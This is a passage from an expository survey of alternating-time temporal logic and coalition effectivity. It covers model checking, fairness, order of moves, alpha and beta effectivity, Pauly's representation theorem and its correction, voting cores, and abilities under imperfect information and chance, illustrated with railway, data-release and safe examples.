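Alur and colleagues illustrate the computation with a model of a train approaching a gate at a railway crossing, where a controller decides whether to let it in. In each state, either the train or the controller has a choice, but not both.

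| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| *away*: outside, no request | train | *away* (stay), *waiting* (ask to enter) |
| *waiting*: outside, request made | controller | *cleared* (grant), *away* (deny), *waiting* (delay) |
| *cleared*: outside, with permission | train | *inside* (enter), *away* (give up permission) |
| *inside*: in the gate | controller | *inside* (keep the gate closed), *away* (reopen it) |

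Suppose we want to know where the train can guarantee that it will eventually be inside. We start with the goal set, {*inside*}, and add states as follows:

1. We add *cleared*, because the train can choose to enter from there.
2. We don't add *waiting*, because the controller can deny or delay the request.
3. We don't add *away* either, because from there the train can reach only *away* and *waiting*, and neither is in the set.

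No more states can be added, so the train can guarantee the outcome only from *cleared* and *inside*. For the train and the controller together, we can also add *waiting* after *cleared*, and then *away*, so the two can bring the train inside from every state.

For "always" goals, we start with every state that satisfies the goal and remove the unsafe ones. To find the states from which the controller can keep the train outside for ever, we start with *away*, *waiting* and *cleared*. We remove *cleared*, because the train can enter from there. We keep *waiting*, because the controller can deny the request, and *away*, because both of the train's options lead to states still in the set. A second check removes nothing, so the answer is {*away*, *waiting*}. The computation also yields a strategy, which is to deny or delay every request.

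When agents move simultaneously, as in the release example, the program has to check each joint action of the coalition against every combination of actions by the other agents. To find out whether a can force the next state into {q1}, it looks for a row of the release table that leads only to q1. No row does, so a cannot force this outcome.

A formula may contain other ability formulas. For example, one requirement on the crossing is that whenever the train is inside, the controller can force it out in the next step. The program first finds the states from which the controller can force the train to be outside in the next step, which are *away*, *waiting* and *inside*. It treats this set as a new letter, then checks that the set contains *inside*, the only state where the train is in the gate.

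### What the computation costs

Alur and colleagues prove that ATL model checking takes time proportional to m × l, where m is the number of transitions and l is the length of the formula. To find m, we add up the number of combinations of actions available in each state, which gives nine for the crossing.

This can still take a long time because m can be enormous. Twenty agents with two actions each have over a million combinations of actions in a single state. Laroussinie and colleagues point out that a compact description, such as a list of conditions under which each next state follows, can avoid writing out every combination. The standard algorithm then takes time exponential in the size of the description. They show that with such a description the problem is complete for a class called Δ₃ᴾ, which contains NP, so a fast general method is unlikely.

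The number of states can also make checking difficult, since a system described by thirty on/off variables can have more than a billion states. For ATL*, the time needed to check a formula also grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length in the worst case.

Pauly studied a different problem, deciding whether a formula of coalition logic is true in at least one model. This problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a great deal of time. Pauly attributes the difficulty to agents being able to combine their strategies when they form a coalition.

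### Assumptions about the other agents

In the crossing, the train can't guarantee entry from *away*, because the controller might refuse for ever. We may have good reason to think it won't, and Alur and colleagues let a modeller rule out some behaviour of this kind with fairness conditions, which restrict what agents do in the long run.

Under a strong fairness condition, a controller that gets infinitely many opportunities to grant a request must grant infinitely many requests. The train can then guarantee entry by requesting permission whenever it is outside and entering as soon as it has permission. A weak fairness condition only forbids the controller from leaving a request pending for ever. The train then can't guarantee entry, because the controller can deny every request.

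Such a guarantee depends on its fairness condition. The algorithm can compute what follows from that condition, but we need separate evidence that the real controller satisfies it.

### Matching pennies

Even if one side can't guarantee its goal, the other side may be unable to guarantee the opposite. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Neither player can guarantee a win, because whichever side a player chooses, the other player has a choice that beats it.

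| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | match | differ |
| **Player 1: tails** | differ | match |

Player 1 can't guarantee a match because no row contains only matches, and player 2 can't guarantee a difference because no column contains only differences. Every round has a winner, but neither player has a strategy that guarantees a win. Logicians call a goal like this undetermined.

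Alur and colleagues use a structure of this shape to distinguish the claim that player 1 can enforce a match from the claim that player 2 can't avoid one. The first implies the second, because a strategy that enforces a match defeats every attempt to avoid it. The converse fails in matching pennies, where player 2 can't avoid a match but player 1 can't enforce one. The converse does hold for the grand coalition, by the principle that if the empty coalition can't guarantee not-φ, the grand coalition can guarantee φ.

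No goal is undetermined if only one agent has a choice in each state. In the crossing, for example, the train can't guarantee entry from *away*, and the controller can guarantee that the train stays out.

The release example is also determined, even though a and h choose simultaneously. Either agent can keep the data in, so neither can force it out alone. But suppose h has the more demanding goal of blocking if a sends and approving if a holds, so that it stops every release without ever blocking needlessly. Agent h can't guarantee this, because a may hold when h blocks and send when h approves. Agent a can't guarantee that h fails, either, because h may guess right. To state the goal in ATL, we would have to replace q2 with three states that record how the data stayed in, but the two agents would then have exactly the same powers as in matching pennies.

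### The order of moves

A player who saw the other's coin first would win matching pennies every time. Alur and colleagues give a similar example with two on/off variables. A process controls x, which starts off, and can switch it on but not off again. Its environment controls y and can set it either way at every step. The environment can keep the two equal forever if it can respond to the new value of x within the same step, but it can't guarantee that they are equal if it sets y without knowing that value. The same sequences of states are possible in both versions, so describing only those sequences leaves out the difference in ability.

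ATL represents the order in which agents move by changing the structure. Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies*, put the order into the formula instead. They write ⟨⟨C⟩⟩_P, where P lists all the agents in the order they move in every state. Each agent sees the actions of those before it in the list, and its strategy may respond to them. This suits situations such as a market where a leading firm sets its output first and its competitors then react.

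In one of their examples, player 2 wins if its action matches player 1's, and player 3's action makes no difference. Player 2 can't guarantee a win in ordinary ATL, but it can when the players act in the order (1, 2, 3), by copying player 1's action.

Newman and colleagues prove that for any fixed order of play, exactly one side can force its goal in the next step. If C can't guarantee φ, then the other agents, moving in the same order, can guarantee not-φ, so no goal is undetermined. This helps explain why undetermined goals arise in ATL, where a coalition has to commit to its actions before it learns what the others are doing. Testing player 1 in effect makes player 1 move first, and testing player 2 makes player 2 move first. Both tests can fail because each puts the tested player at a disadvantage, which no single order of play could do to both.

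Moving later never reduces a coalition's ability, because an agent that sees more can ignore what it has seen and act as it would have acted before. The order of moves matters only because it determines which outsiders each member can respond to, so changing the order among the members makes no difference if each can still respond to the same outsiders. For example, if agents 1 and 3 form a coalition without agent 2, both members act before they know what agent 2 does in the order (1, 3, 2), but agent 3 can respond to agent 2 in the order (1, 2, 3). The coalition can guarantee some goals only in the second order.

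Newman and colleagues also show that the same formulas of their logic hold whether an agent sees the earlier agents' actions at each step or knows their complete strategies in advance, so the order can also represent which agents know the others' strategies. An AI agent that acts at the same time as its operator, but knows exactly which rule the operator follows, would therefore have the abilities of an agent that moves second.

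With the extra expressive power, checking a formula still takes time polynomial in the size of the model if the model lists all its transitions. If the model is described compactly, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. The difficulty grows with the number of times the order switches between coalition members and outsiders.

If a game is already determined when everybody moves at once, each coalition has the same powers whatever order the players move in. The original release example is such a game. An operator who sees a's choice before deciding still can't force the data out, because a may have held. Seeing h's decision first doesn't help a either if h has blocked.

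With the more demanding goal, the order of moves matters. If h sees a's choice first, h can block every *send* and approve every *hold*. Operators who review requests usually see what an agent proposes before they decide, and a model with simultaneous moves would then understate what they can guarantee.

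## The same notion in game theory and social choice

Each ATL formula about the release example expresses whether one coalition can guarantee one statement. An effectivity function E records everything that every coalition can guarantee in one round of choices. For each coalition C, it lists the sets of outcomes within which C can force the result to lie. If X is one of these sets, we write X ∈ E(C) and call C effective for X.

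The idea comes from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn the votes or preferences of their members into a decision. Moulin and Peleg (1982) used effectivity functions in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* to describe the blocking power of coalitions in a committee whose members may coordinate their votes. A coalition that can force the result into a set can veto every outcome outside that set. Abdou and Keiding wrote a book on the subject in 1991, *Effectivity Functions in Social Choice*.

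Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, brought the idea into logic. He gave every state of a model its own effectivity function and treated the outcomes as states, so that one vote can lead to another. The formula [C]φ is true at a state if and only if the set of states where φ is true belongs to E(C) at that state. Since [C]φ means the same as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ, the one-step formulas of ATL describe the same kind of power that Moulin and Peleg studied in committees.

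### The release example as a table of powers

The release example has two outcomes, "out" and "in". Its full effectivity function is:

| Coalition | Sets it can force |
|---|---|
| nobody (∅) | {out, in} |
| a | {in}, {out, in} |
| h | {in}, {out, in} |
| a and h | {out}, {in}, {out, in} |

The set {out, in} appears in every row because the result is certain to be one or the other.

This table leaves out the actions. The row for a gives no sign of *send*, because sending leaves both outcomes open and so forces only {out, in}. Only the {out} in the last row shows that a has some action besides *hold*.

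Pauly discusses a game with a similar feature. One strategy guarantees a player outcome x, and another guarantees only "x or y". The second adds nothing to the player's effectivity, but a player who prefers y to x may well choose it. Similarly, an agent a that wants the data to get out will choose *send*, even though that action guarantees it nothing.

### One choice for all replies, or a reply to each choice

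"Can force" has two possible meanings when agents choose at the same time, and game theorists have a name for each:

- C is **alpha-effective** for X if C has a joint choice such that, for every choice by the other agents, the outcome lies in X.
- C is **beta-effective** for X if, for every choice by the other agents, C has a joint choice such that the outcome lies in X.

The definitions differ only in the order of "C has a joint choice" and "for every choice by the other agents". Alpha-effectivity requires a single joint choice that works whatever the others choose, while beta-effectivity lets C's choice depend on theirs. The operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ and the release table above both express alpha-effectivity. *A Logic of Games and Propositional Control* (Troquard, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) describes alpha-effectivity as pessimistic and beta-effectivity as optimistic.

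Alpha-effectivity implies beta-effectivity, because a choice that guarantees an outcome whatever the other players do is also a successful response to each of their possible choices. The converse fails in matching pennies, where player 1 has a winning response to heads and another to tails, but no single choice that wins against both.

A coalition C is beta-effective for X exactly when the agents outside C can't guarantee that X fails.

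Beta-powers can also conflict. In matching pennies, player 1 is beta-effective for a match and player 2 is beta-effective for a difference, but no round can end in both. Each player can guarantee their outcome only by choosing after the other, and they can't both choose last. So we can't assume that separate coalitions could all exercise their beta-powers in the same round. They can all exercise their alpha-powers together, because no coalition needs to know the others' choices before making its own.

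The orders of play that Newman and colleagues add to ATL connect the two notions. If all the members of C move before the outsiders, C can force exactly the sets for which it is alpha-effective. If they all move after the outsiders, C can force the sets for which it is beta-effective. If members and outsiders alternate, C can force at least the sets in the first case and at most those in the second.

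### Which tables are possible

The designer of a committee or an approval process might start with the powers she wants people to have, then look for a procedure that grants them. Some tables of powers can't come from any procedure. For example, she can't let a get the data out single-handedly and also let h keep it in single-handedly, because if both used their power, the data would have to be both out and in.

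Pauly calls an effectivity function playable if it meets the conditions below. Here S is the set of all outcomes, N is the set of all agents, and C and D are any coalitions.

| Condition | Exact form | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | ∅ is not in E(C) | No coalition can rule out every outcome. |
| Safety | S is in E(C) | Every coalition can be sure that one of the outcomes will happen. |
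| Outcome monotonicity | If X is in E(C) and Y contains X, then Y is in E(C) | A coalition that can reach a strict goal can reach a looser one. |
| N-maximality | If the complement of X is not in E(∅), then X is in E(N) | If nothing excludes X from the start, all the agents together can bring it about. |
| Superadditivity | If C and D have no members in common, X is in E(C) and Y is in E(D), then the overlap of X and Y is in E(C ∪ D) | Separate coalitions can use their powers at the same time. |

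These are the principles of coalition logic, restated for sets of outcomes. The release table meets all five. The designer's table does not, because {out} and {in} share no outcome, so a and h together would have to be able to force the empty set, which is impossible.

### From a table back to a game

The alpha-effectivity function of any game form (a game without preferences) is playable. Pauly's representation theorem adds the converse, that every playable effectivity function is the alpha-effectivity function of some game form. If the theorem is right, the five playability conditions describe exactly the distributions of power that games can produce. The theorem extends earlier results by Moulin and by Peleg.

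To prove the converse, one has to build a game form from nothing but a table. Baston and Capretta, in *Game Forms for Coalition Effectivity Functions*, give a simpler construction than Pauly's:

1. Each agent names a coalition that it belongs to, a set X for which that coalition is effective, one outcome in X, and a whole number.
2. A coalition cooperates if all its members have named it and have also named the same set.
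3. Only outcomes that lie in the sets of all the cooperating coalitions remain possible. Superadditivity and liveness ensure that there is at least one.
4. The agents' numbers are summed and divided by the number of agents, and the remainder picks out one agent. If the outcome that this agent named is still possible, it is the result. Otherwise a fixed rule picks one of the possible outcomes.

We can apply this to the release table. If a names the coalition {a} and the set {in}, the data stays in no matter what h does. If both agents name the coalition {a, h} and the set {out}, the data goes out. But a can't get it out alone, because even if a names {a, h} and {out}, h can name {h} and {in}. Then {a, h} doesn't cooperate, and the data stays in.

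The numbers prevent coalitions from gaining powers that the table doesn't give them. Whatever numbers the members of C choose, an outsider can choose hers so that the remainder selects her. She can then name any outcome that is still possible, including one that C wants to avoid. This procedure would be impractical for a real committee, but the theorem only requires that some game form with the right powers exists.

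### The error for infinite sets of outcomes

In *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini showed that Pauly's theorem is false as stated, because some playable functions with infinitely many outcomes do not come from any game form.

Their counterexample has one player, a, and the outcomes are the natural numbers. The player is effective for every infinite set of numbers and for no finite one. So it can force the result to be even, or force it to be prime, but it can't force it to be 7 or one of the first million numbers. The empty coalition is effective for every set that leaves out only finitely many numbers.

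This function is playable. Liveness, safety and monotonicity are easy to check. For N-maximality, suppose that the complement of X is not in E(∅). Then the complement leaves out infinitely many numbers, so X is infinite and a is effective for it. For superadditivity, removing finitely many numbers from an infinite set leaves an infinite set, so if a is effective for a set, it is also effective for the intersection of that set with any set in E(∅). The intersection of two sets in E(∅) is also in E(∅), because it leaves out only finitely many numbers.

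However, no game form has this function. In a one-player game form, each action leads to exactly one outcome. If some action leads to 7, the player can force the finite set {7}. The same applies to any other number.

Pauly's proof fails for the empty coalition. To show that a coalition keeps its power over X in the constructed game, he has its members name X. This step works for any coalition with members, but the empty coalition has no one to name X. In the counterexample, the empty coalition should be effective for the set of all numbers except 1, but in the constructed game agent a can name the set of all numbers and then pick 1. The proof for the coalition of all agents relies on the proof for the empty coalition, so it fails too.

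Goranko and colleagues repair the theorem by adding a condition. They call a playable function truly playable if the sets that the empty coalition can force include a smallest one, contained in all the others. In a game form, this is the set of outcomes that can actually occur. The counterexample has no such set, because removing a number from any set that leaves out only finitely many gives a smaller set of the same kind. An equivalent condition is that whenever all the agents together can force the result into X, they can force one particular outcome in X. The corrected theorem is that an effectivity function comes from a game form if and only if it is truly playable.

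The correction makes no difference when the number of outcomes is finite. By superadditivity, the empty coalition can force the overlap of any two sets that it can force. With finitely many sets, repeating this step gives the smallest set it can force. Every finite playable function is therefore truly playable, and the theorem holds for the release example and for any committee with a finite list of options.

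Even then, Pauly's original construction needs a small repair, because it lets agents pick an outcome that is in the table but can't occur. Goranko and colleagues fix this by letting agents pick only outcomes that all the agents together can force exactly.

Playable functions that fail the extra condition can still be read naturally as describing situations where something other than the agents settles part of the result. Goranko and colleagues show that we can recover a game form by adding a player, the "decider", who makes the remaining choice. In the counterexample, a chooses an infinite set and the decider chooses a number from it. Each non-empty coalition of the original agents keeps exactly the powers it had, but the empty coalition loses some, because a can leave every number open and the decider can then pick any of them.

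Logicians can keep using Pauly's principles, because every formula of coalition logic that is true in all truly playable models is also true in all playable models. Goranko and colleagues had to extend the language to express the difference between the two kinds of model.

### Majority rule

Three voters choose between "yes" and "no" by majority. The effectivity function depends only on how many voters a coalition has:

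| Coalition | Sets it can force |
|---|---|
| nobody, or any one voter | {yes, no} |
| any two voters, or all three | {yes}, {no}, {yes, no} |

Pauly proves that, with an odd number of voters, two further conditions distinguish majority votes of this kind from the other playable functions. The conditions are that any majority can force whatever all the voters together can force, and that at most two outcomes are possible.

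A single voter can't guarantee either result, because the other two may both vote against her. Knowing their votes in advance wouldn't help her in that case, so she isn't beta-effective for either result. Yet her vote decides the result whenever the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways they can vote. So a coalition with no power in the table may still have considerable influence over the result. Measuring that influence would require an assumption about how the others are likely to vote.

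Coalitions of equal size can have very different powers in a longer procedure. In an example from Pauly, a six-member body has to pass a law. A subcommittee of members 2, 3 and 4 first decides by majority which of two versions to propose. All six then vote on it, and member 1, the chair, breaks ties. If the proposal fails, it goes back to the subcommittee, which may submit the same version again.

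| Coalition | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | version 1, version 2, or deadlock for ever |
| 1, 4, 5 | that some version passes, or deadlock for ever |
| 2, 3, 4 | that no version except the one it wants ever passes |
| 4, 5, 6 | nothing |

Members 1, 2 and 3 control both stages. With the chair's casting vote, members 1, 4 and 5 can pass or reject any proposal, but they can't choose the version because they have only one of the three votes on the subcommittee. Members 2, 3 and 4 can prevent version 2 from ever passing by always proposing version 1, but the other three can vote version 1 down every time. Members 4, 5 and 6 have no power, because members 1, 2 and 3 can force any outcome.

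### Voting by veto

Under voting by veto, voters remove alternatives instead of choosing one. Suppose there are two voters and three alternatives, x, y and z. Voter 1 strikes out one alternative, voter 2 strikes out one of the remaining two, and the last one wins.

| Coalition | Sets it can force |
|---|---|
| nobody | {x, y, z} |
| either voter alone | {x, y}, {x, z}, {y, z}, {x, y, z} |
| both voters | every non-empty set |

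Voter 1 can exclude any one alternative. Voter 2 can too, by following a rule such as "strike out x unless voter 1 has already done so". Neither can secure a particular alternative, because the other can strike it out.

Voter 2 sees voter 1's choice before deciding, but this gives her no more power than voter 1 has. Knowing voter 2's whole rule in advance would not help voter 1 either, because the order of play makes no difference when every goal is determined.

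Voter 1 can exclude z and voter 2 can exclude x, so the two voters can force y by using their separate vetoes. In the release example, however, agents a and h can each exclude "out" but neither can exclude "in", so no combination of their separate vetoes leaves only "out". They can release the data only by acting together. Playability allows this because superadditivity sets a minimum for what a larger coalition can do but no maximum.

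### Adding preferences

The tables so far leave out the agents' preferences. A game form becomes a game when we add each player's ranking of the outcomes. Pauly notes that his analysis concerns what individuals and groups can achieve, independently of what they prefer. He adds that predicting what they will do also requires their preferences, and suggests using the core to include them.

The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can overturn. A coalition C can overturn an outcome x if it is effective for some set of outcomes X such that every member of C prefers every outcome in X to x. Moulin and Peleg extended this idea from simple games, in which a coalition either wins or loses, as under majority rule, to effectivity functions.

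Suppose three voters have to choose one of x, y and z. Each names one alternative, and any alternative that gets at least two votes wins. If all three voters name different alternatives, the one that voter 1 named wins. Any two voters can force any result by naming the same alternative. No voter can force anything alone, not even voter 1, because the other two can outvote her.

The voters rank the alternatives as follows:

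| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 2 and 3 both prefer z to x, so they can overturn x. Voters 1 and 3 both prefer x to y, so they can overturn y. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer y to z, so they can overturn z. Every alternative loses to another one that two voters prefer and can force, and the core is empty. (The cycle in the majority's preferences is known as Condorcet's paradox.)

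We know exactly what every coalition can do here and what every voter wants, but the core still doesn't predict a result. An actual vote will produce one. If all three voters name their favourites, x wins because voter 1 breaks the tie. If voter 2 breaks ties instead, y wins, although the effectivity function is the same. The result can therefore depend on details of the procedure that the effectivity function leaves out, and on which two voters reach an agreement and keep to it.

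Majority power doesn't always lead to an empty core. If voter 3 ranked y first instead, everyone's power would stay the same, but y would be in the core, because any two voters would include at least one whose favourite was y.

Voting by veto is more stable. Suppose voter 1 ranks the three alternatives x, y, z and voter 2 ranks them z, y, x. Voter 1 can overturn z by excluding it, since she prefers both of the others, and voter 2 can overturn x in the same way. Neither voter alone can overturn y, because neither can force her favourite, and they can't overturn it together, because no alternative is better than y for both. So the core contains only y. If both voters ranked x first, the core would contain only x. The voters have the same powers in both cases, so the prediction changes because their preferences do.

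The core of this veto procedure is never empty if the voters rank the alternatives without ties. Each voter alone can overturn only her last choice, so at least one of the three alternatives survives individual objections. The two voters together can still overturn a survivor in favour of an alternative they both prefer, but that alternative isn't last on either list, so it is a survivor too. These improvements can't go on forever, so some alternative must be in the core. Moulin and Peleg studied the effectivity functions whose core is non-empty whatever the preferences are.

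The core is one standard of stability, and Nash equilibrium is another. In a Nash equilibrium, no player would do better by changing their own choice while everyone else's stays the same. Troquard and colleagues discuss an example from Allan Gibbard about two people who each own a white shirt and a blue shirt. In a simplified version, the first person only wants their shirts to match and the second only wants them to differ. This is matching pennies again, and it has no Nash equilibrium, because whichever person is unhappy can change shirts. But every outcome is in the core. To overturn a mismatch, the first person would need a shirt that guarantees a match whatever the second wears, and neither shirt does. The second person can't overturn a match for the same reason.

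The core can be empty when power is widely shared, and it can include every outcome when nobody has enough power to object. Even if we know everyone's powers and preferences, we have to decide which objections count before we can predict an outcome.

### The release example with goals

Preferences are simpler when each agent has a single goal that is either met or not. In *Effectivity functions and efficient coalitions in Boolean games*, Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and Lang (2012) study games in which each player controls some on/off variables and has a goal that can involve any player's variables. The release example fits this format, since agent a controls whether it sends, h controls whether to approve, and "out" means that both variables are on.

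Bonzon and colleagues leave the goals out when they study effectivity, then put them back to ask which coalitions can guarantee that all their members' goals are met. They call these coalitions efficient. In the release example, the answer depends entirely on who wants what:

| a's goal | h's goal | Efficient coalitions with at least one member |
|---|---|---|
| out | out | {a, h} |
| out | in | {h} |
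| in | out | {a} |
| in | in | {a}, {h}, {a, h} |

The effectivity function is the same in all four rows. If both agents want the data out, neither can guarantee it alone, but together they can. If only a wants it out, h can get what it wants alone, and no coalition that includes a is efficient. Adding a to the coalition {h} lets the coalition force more, but also adds a goal that conflicts with h's.

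## Ability with limited knowledge, limited memory and chance

In basic ATL, a strategy may depend on everything about the current state, including facts the agent can't observe. Suppose agent a stands in front of a locked safe with a three-digit code. The model needs 1,000 locked states, one for each code from 000 to 999. In each of these states, a can dial any number, and the safe opens if the number matches the code.

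If the code is 427, dialling 427 opens the safe, and the same holds for every other code. Agent a therefore has the strategy "dial the code, whatever it is", so basic ATL counts it as able to open the safe, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X open is true in every state. But the agent doesn't know the code, and no single number opens the safe in all 1,000 states. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) describes this kind of ability as what a coalition might achieve "if allowed to make lucky guesses along the way".

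### Uniform strategies

To represent what an agent can observe, we add a relation ~ₐ to the concurrent game structure, where q ~ₐ q′ means that agent a can't tell state q from state q′. The agent must have the same actions in both states, because otherwise it could tell them apart by its options. A strategy s is uniform if s(q) = s(q′) whenever q ~ₐ q′. Agent a can't tell the locked states apart, so if it follows a uniform strategy that depends only on the current state, it dials the same number in all of them.

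The example of the robots and the carriage shows how an agent can lose an ability in this way. Robot 1 could keep the carriage away from position 1 by waiting when the carriage was at 0 and pushing when it was at 2. *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability*, by Jamroga and Bulling, describes a variant in which positions 0 and 2 look the same to robot 1. Its old strategy isn't uniform, and no uniform strategy keeps the carriage away from position 1.

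### Knowing that a strategy wins and knowing which

Uniformity alone doesn't solve the problem of the safe. "Always dial 427" is a uniform strategy, and it opens the safe if the code happens to be 427. So we also have to decide where a strategy must succeed:

- Objective ability requires a uniform strategy that succeeds from the actual state.
- Subjective ability requires a uniform strategy that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible.

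Agent a has the objective ability to open the safe, whatever the code is. It can even know that a winning strategy exists, since it knows that for each possible code some number works. But no single number works for every possible code, so it doesn't know which strategy wins.

For a coalition, the usual subjective definition of ability requires the joint strategy to succeed from every state that at least one member considers possible. Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2015), in *Approximating Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, illustrate this with two vehicles at an intersection. Neither can see where the other is, and they collide only if both are inside and leave at the same moment. The rule "enter when outside, leave when inside" makes them collide on the second move if both start outside, but makes them swap places forever if one starts inside. So two vehicles that start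 outside have the objective ability to collide, but they don't know how to ensure it.

Singh's *Know-How* similarly distinguishes basic actions, which an agent performs with a single choice, from complex ones, which also require knowing which basic action to choose at each stage. Dialling a number is basic, whereas opening the safe is complex. Singh also notes that know-how, like the power to guarantee an outcome, neither entails an intention nor follows from one.

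### Memory

So far a has had only one try. If it can try as often as it likes, whether it can open the safe depends on its memory. Under a memoryless strategy, the agent chooses each action using only what it currently observes. The safe looks the same after a failed attempt, so the agent dials the same number again and never opens the safe if the first number was wrong.

An agent with perfect recall can base its choice on everything it has observed. Its strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action after any two histories the agent cannot tell apart. Such an agent can dial 000, then 001, and so on, and is certain to open the safe within 1,000 attempts.

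| Can a guarantee that the safe eventually opens? | No memory | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| a knows the code | yes | yes |
| a doesn't know the code | no | yes |

Whether an agent counts as memoryless depends partly on what the modeller puts into the states. If the dial keeps showing the last number tried, even a memoryless agent can open the safe. It can read the last number from the dial and always try the next one up, going from 999 back to 000.

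Memory makes no difference in the first row of the table. Jamroga and Bulling point out that the same is true for all ATL formulas when agents have full information, but memory can matter in the richer language ATL\*. In one of their examples, a robot can either clean or deliver a package. A robot without memory can achieve each goal separately but not both, because it makes the same choice whenever it returns to the start.

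If both knowledge and memory are limited, even the principle for the coalition of all agents can fail. In another of Jamroga and Bulling's examples, an absent-minded husband should kiss his wife exactly once in the morning. He can't tell whether he has already kissed her, so a memoryless strategy has him kiss her either every time or never. He is the only agent, and it is possible for him to kiss her exactly once, but no such strategy leads to that outcome.

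### Chance

Many real safes lock after a few failed attempts. Suppose that a gets three tries and that all codes are equally likely. It can't guarantee success, but its chance depends on how it plays:

| How a plays | Chance of opening the safe |
|---|---|
| dials the code, which it knows | 100% |
| dials three different numbers | 0.3% |
| dials a random number each time, without remembering | just under 0.3% |
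| dials the same number three times | 0.1% |

Basic ATL can't distinguish the last three rows, because none of these strategies guarantees success. Probabilistic versions of ATL add a threshold to the ability operator. We write ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≥θ ψ for "C has a strategy that makes the probability of ψ at least θ, whatever the other agents do". If a has a memory but doesn't know the code, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥0.003 F open is true and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩≥0.01 F open is false. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) applies such a logic.

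These formulas are still either true or false. *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues, 2023) contrasts them with logics that have more than two truth values. A third value can mean "unknown", for example when a check covers only the first hundred steps and the goal may still be reached later.

Jaster's account of ability also needed a threshold, and choosing one is still difficult. A burglar's 0.3% chance of opening a safe in three tries is negligible for the owner of one safe. But a burglar who gets three tries at each of 1,000 such safes, with independent codes, has about a 95% chance of opening at least one.

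Even with probabilities, we still have to consider the worst case over what other agents do. If the owner can find out which three numbers agent a will dial, she can pick a different code, and a is certain to fail. If a draws three different numbers at random, its chance of success is 0.3% whatever code she picks. Similarly, a player in matching pennies can't guarantee a win, but can guarantee a one-half chance of winning by tossing the coin.

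Even a probability threshold of 1 is weaker than a guarantee. A memoryless agent that dials at random has a 63% chance of opening the safe within 1,000 attempts, and with unlimited attempts it eventually succeeds with probability 1. But it could still dial wrong numbers for ever, so in basic ATL its success is not guaranteed.

### What limited knowledge costs in verification

With full information, a program can work backwards from the goal, because C can guarantee φ eventually if it can force a move to a state from which it can guarantee φ eventually. This implication no longer holds when C has limited knowledge and no memory.

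Jamroga and Bulling show this with a tired man in a shooting gallery. A rubber duck is in one of two closed cells, and he can shoot left, shoot right or look. If he looks, he sees the duck, but the cells close again a moment later. While he sees the duck on the left, he has a winning memoryless strategy, which is to shoot left when the cells are closed. So by looking he can reach a position from which he can hit the duck. But from the start he has no memoryless strategy that guarantees a hit, because the closed cells look the same before and after he looks. With any such strategy, he must either keep looking for ever or shoot without looking.

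A choice in one state therefore commits the agent to the same choice in every state that looks like it, and the program has to consider the strategy as a whole. *I Would If I Could* (2026), which studies agents whose available actions can change, describes the standard method for memoryless strategies:

1. Guess a uniform strategy for the coalition.
2. Remove every transition that the strategy never uses.
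3. Check that all the remaining paths satisfy the goal.

Steps 2 and 3 are fast, but a real computer has to search for a strategy instead of guessing one. An agent with two actions in each of 30 situations that it can tell apart has over a billion memoryless strategies. The problem is complete for the class Δ₂ᴾ, which contains the problems that a fast program could solve with access to a solver for NP problems.

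Verifying ability becomes even harder computationally when the model is described compactly instead of listing every state. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases for memoryless strategies and corrects an earlier result for compact descriptions. The table lists these results alongside the older ones for full information.

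| What is checked | States listed one by one | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| ATL, full information | polynomial time | EXP-complete |
| ATL, uniform strategies | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| one step ahead, objective ability | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| one step ahead, subjective ability | between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP-complete |

EXP-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case. P^NEXP is like Δ₂ᴾ, except that the solver handles problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. A strategy can be that long because it may need a separate entry for every state that the compact description covers.

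The last two rows differ only in whether the coalition has to know which strategy wins. Objective ability one step ahead depends only on the choice in the actual state, so uniformity imposes no restriction. Subjective ability requires the members to have choices that jointly succeed in every state that any of them considers possible.

### Why perfect recall can make the problem undecidable

For a single agent with perfect recall, checking is possible but takes a lot of computation. We can replace the agent's history with the set of states it still considers possible, which in the safe example is the set of codes not yet ruled out. A finite model has only finitely many such sets, so a program can work through them.

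This method fails for a coalition whose members observe different things. One member's best choice may depend on what another considers possible, which depends on what that member thinks the first considers possible, and so on without limit. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* that no program can answer every question of this kind. Others had announced the result earlier, but nobody had published a proof.

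They start from a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. For any such machine, they construct a game with three agents in which agents 1 and 2 can stay out of an error state for ever if and only if the machine never halts. It works roughly as follows:

- Agent 3's choices lead to many different histories, which stand for the cells of the tape. The histories of one length together spell out the whole tape at one moment.
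- Agents 1 and 2 have to choose actions that match the machine's next step, or the game enters the error state.
- Some histories for neighbouring cells look the same to agent 1, and others look the same to agent 2. Uniformity forces the agent to act alike in both, which carries information from one cell to the next.

A strategy that avoids the error state forever therefore reproduces an endless run of the machine. A program that could always determine whether such a strategy exists could also determine whether any given machine halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

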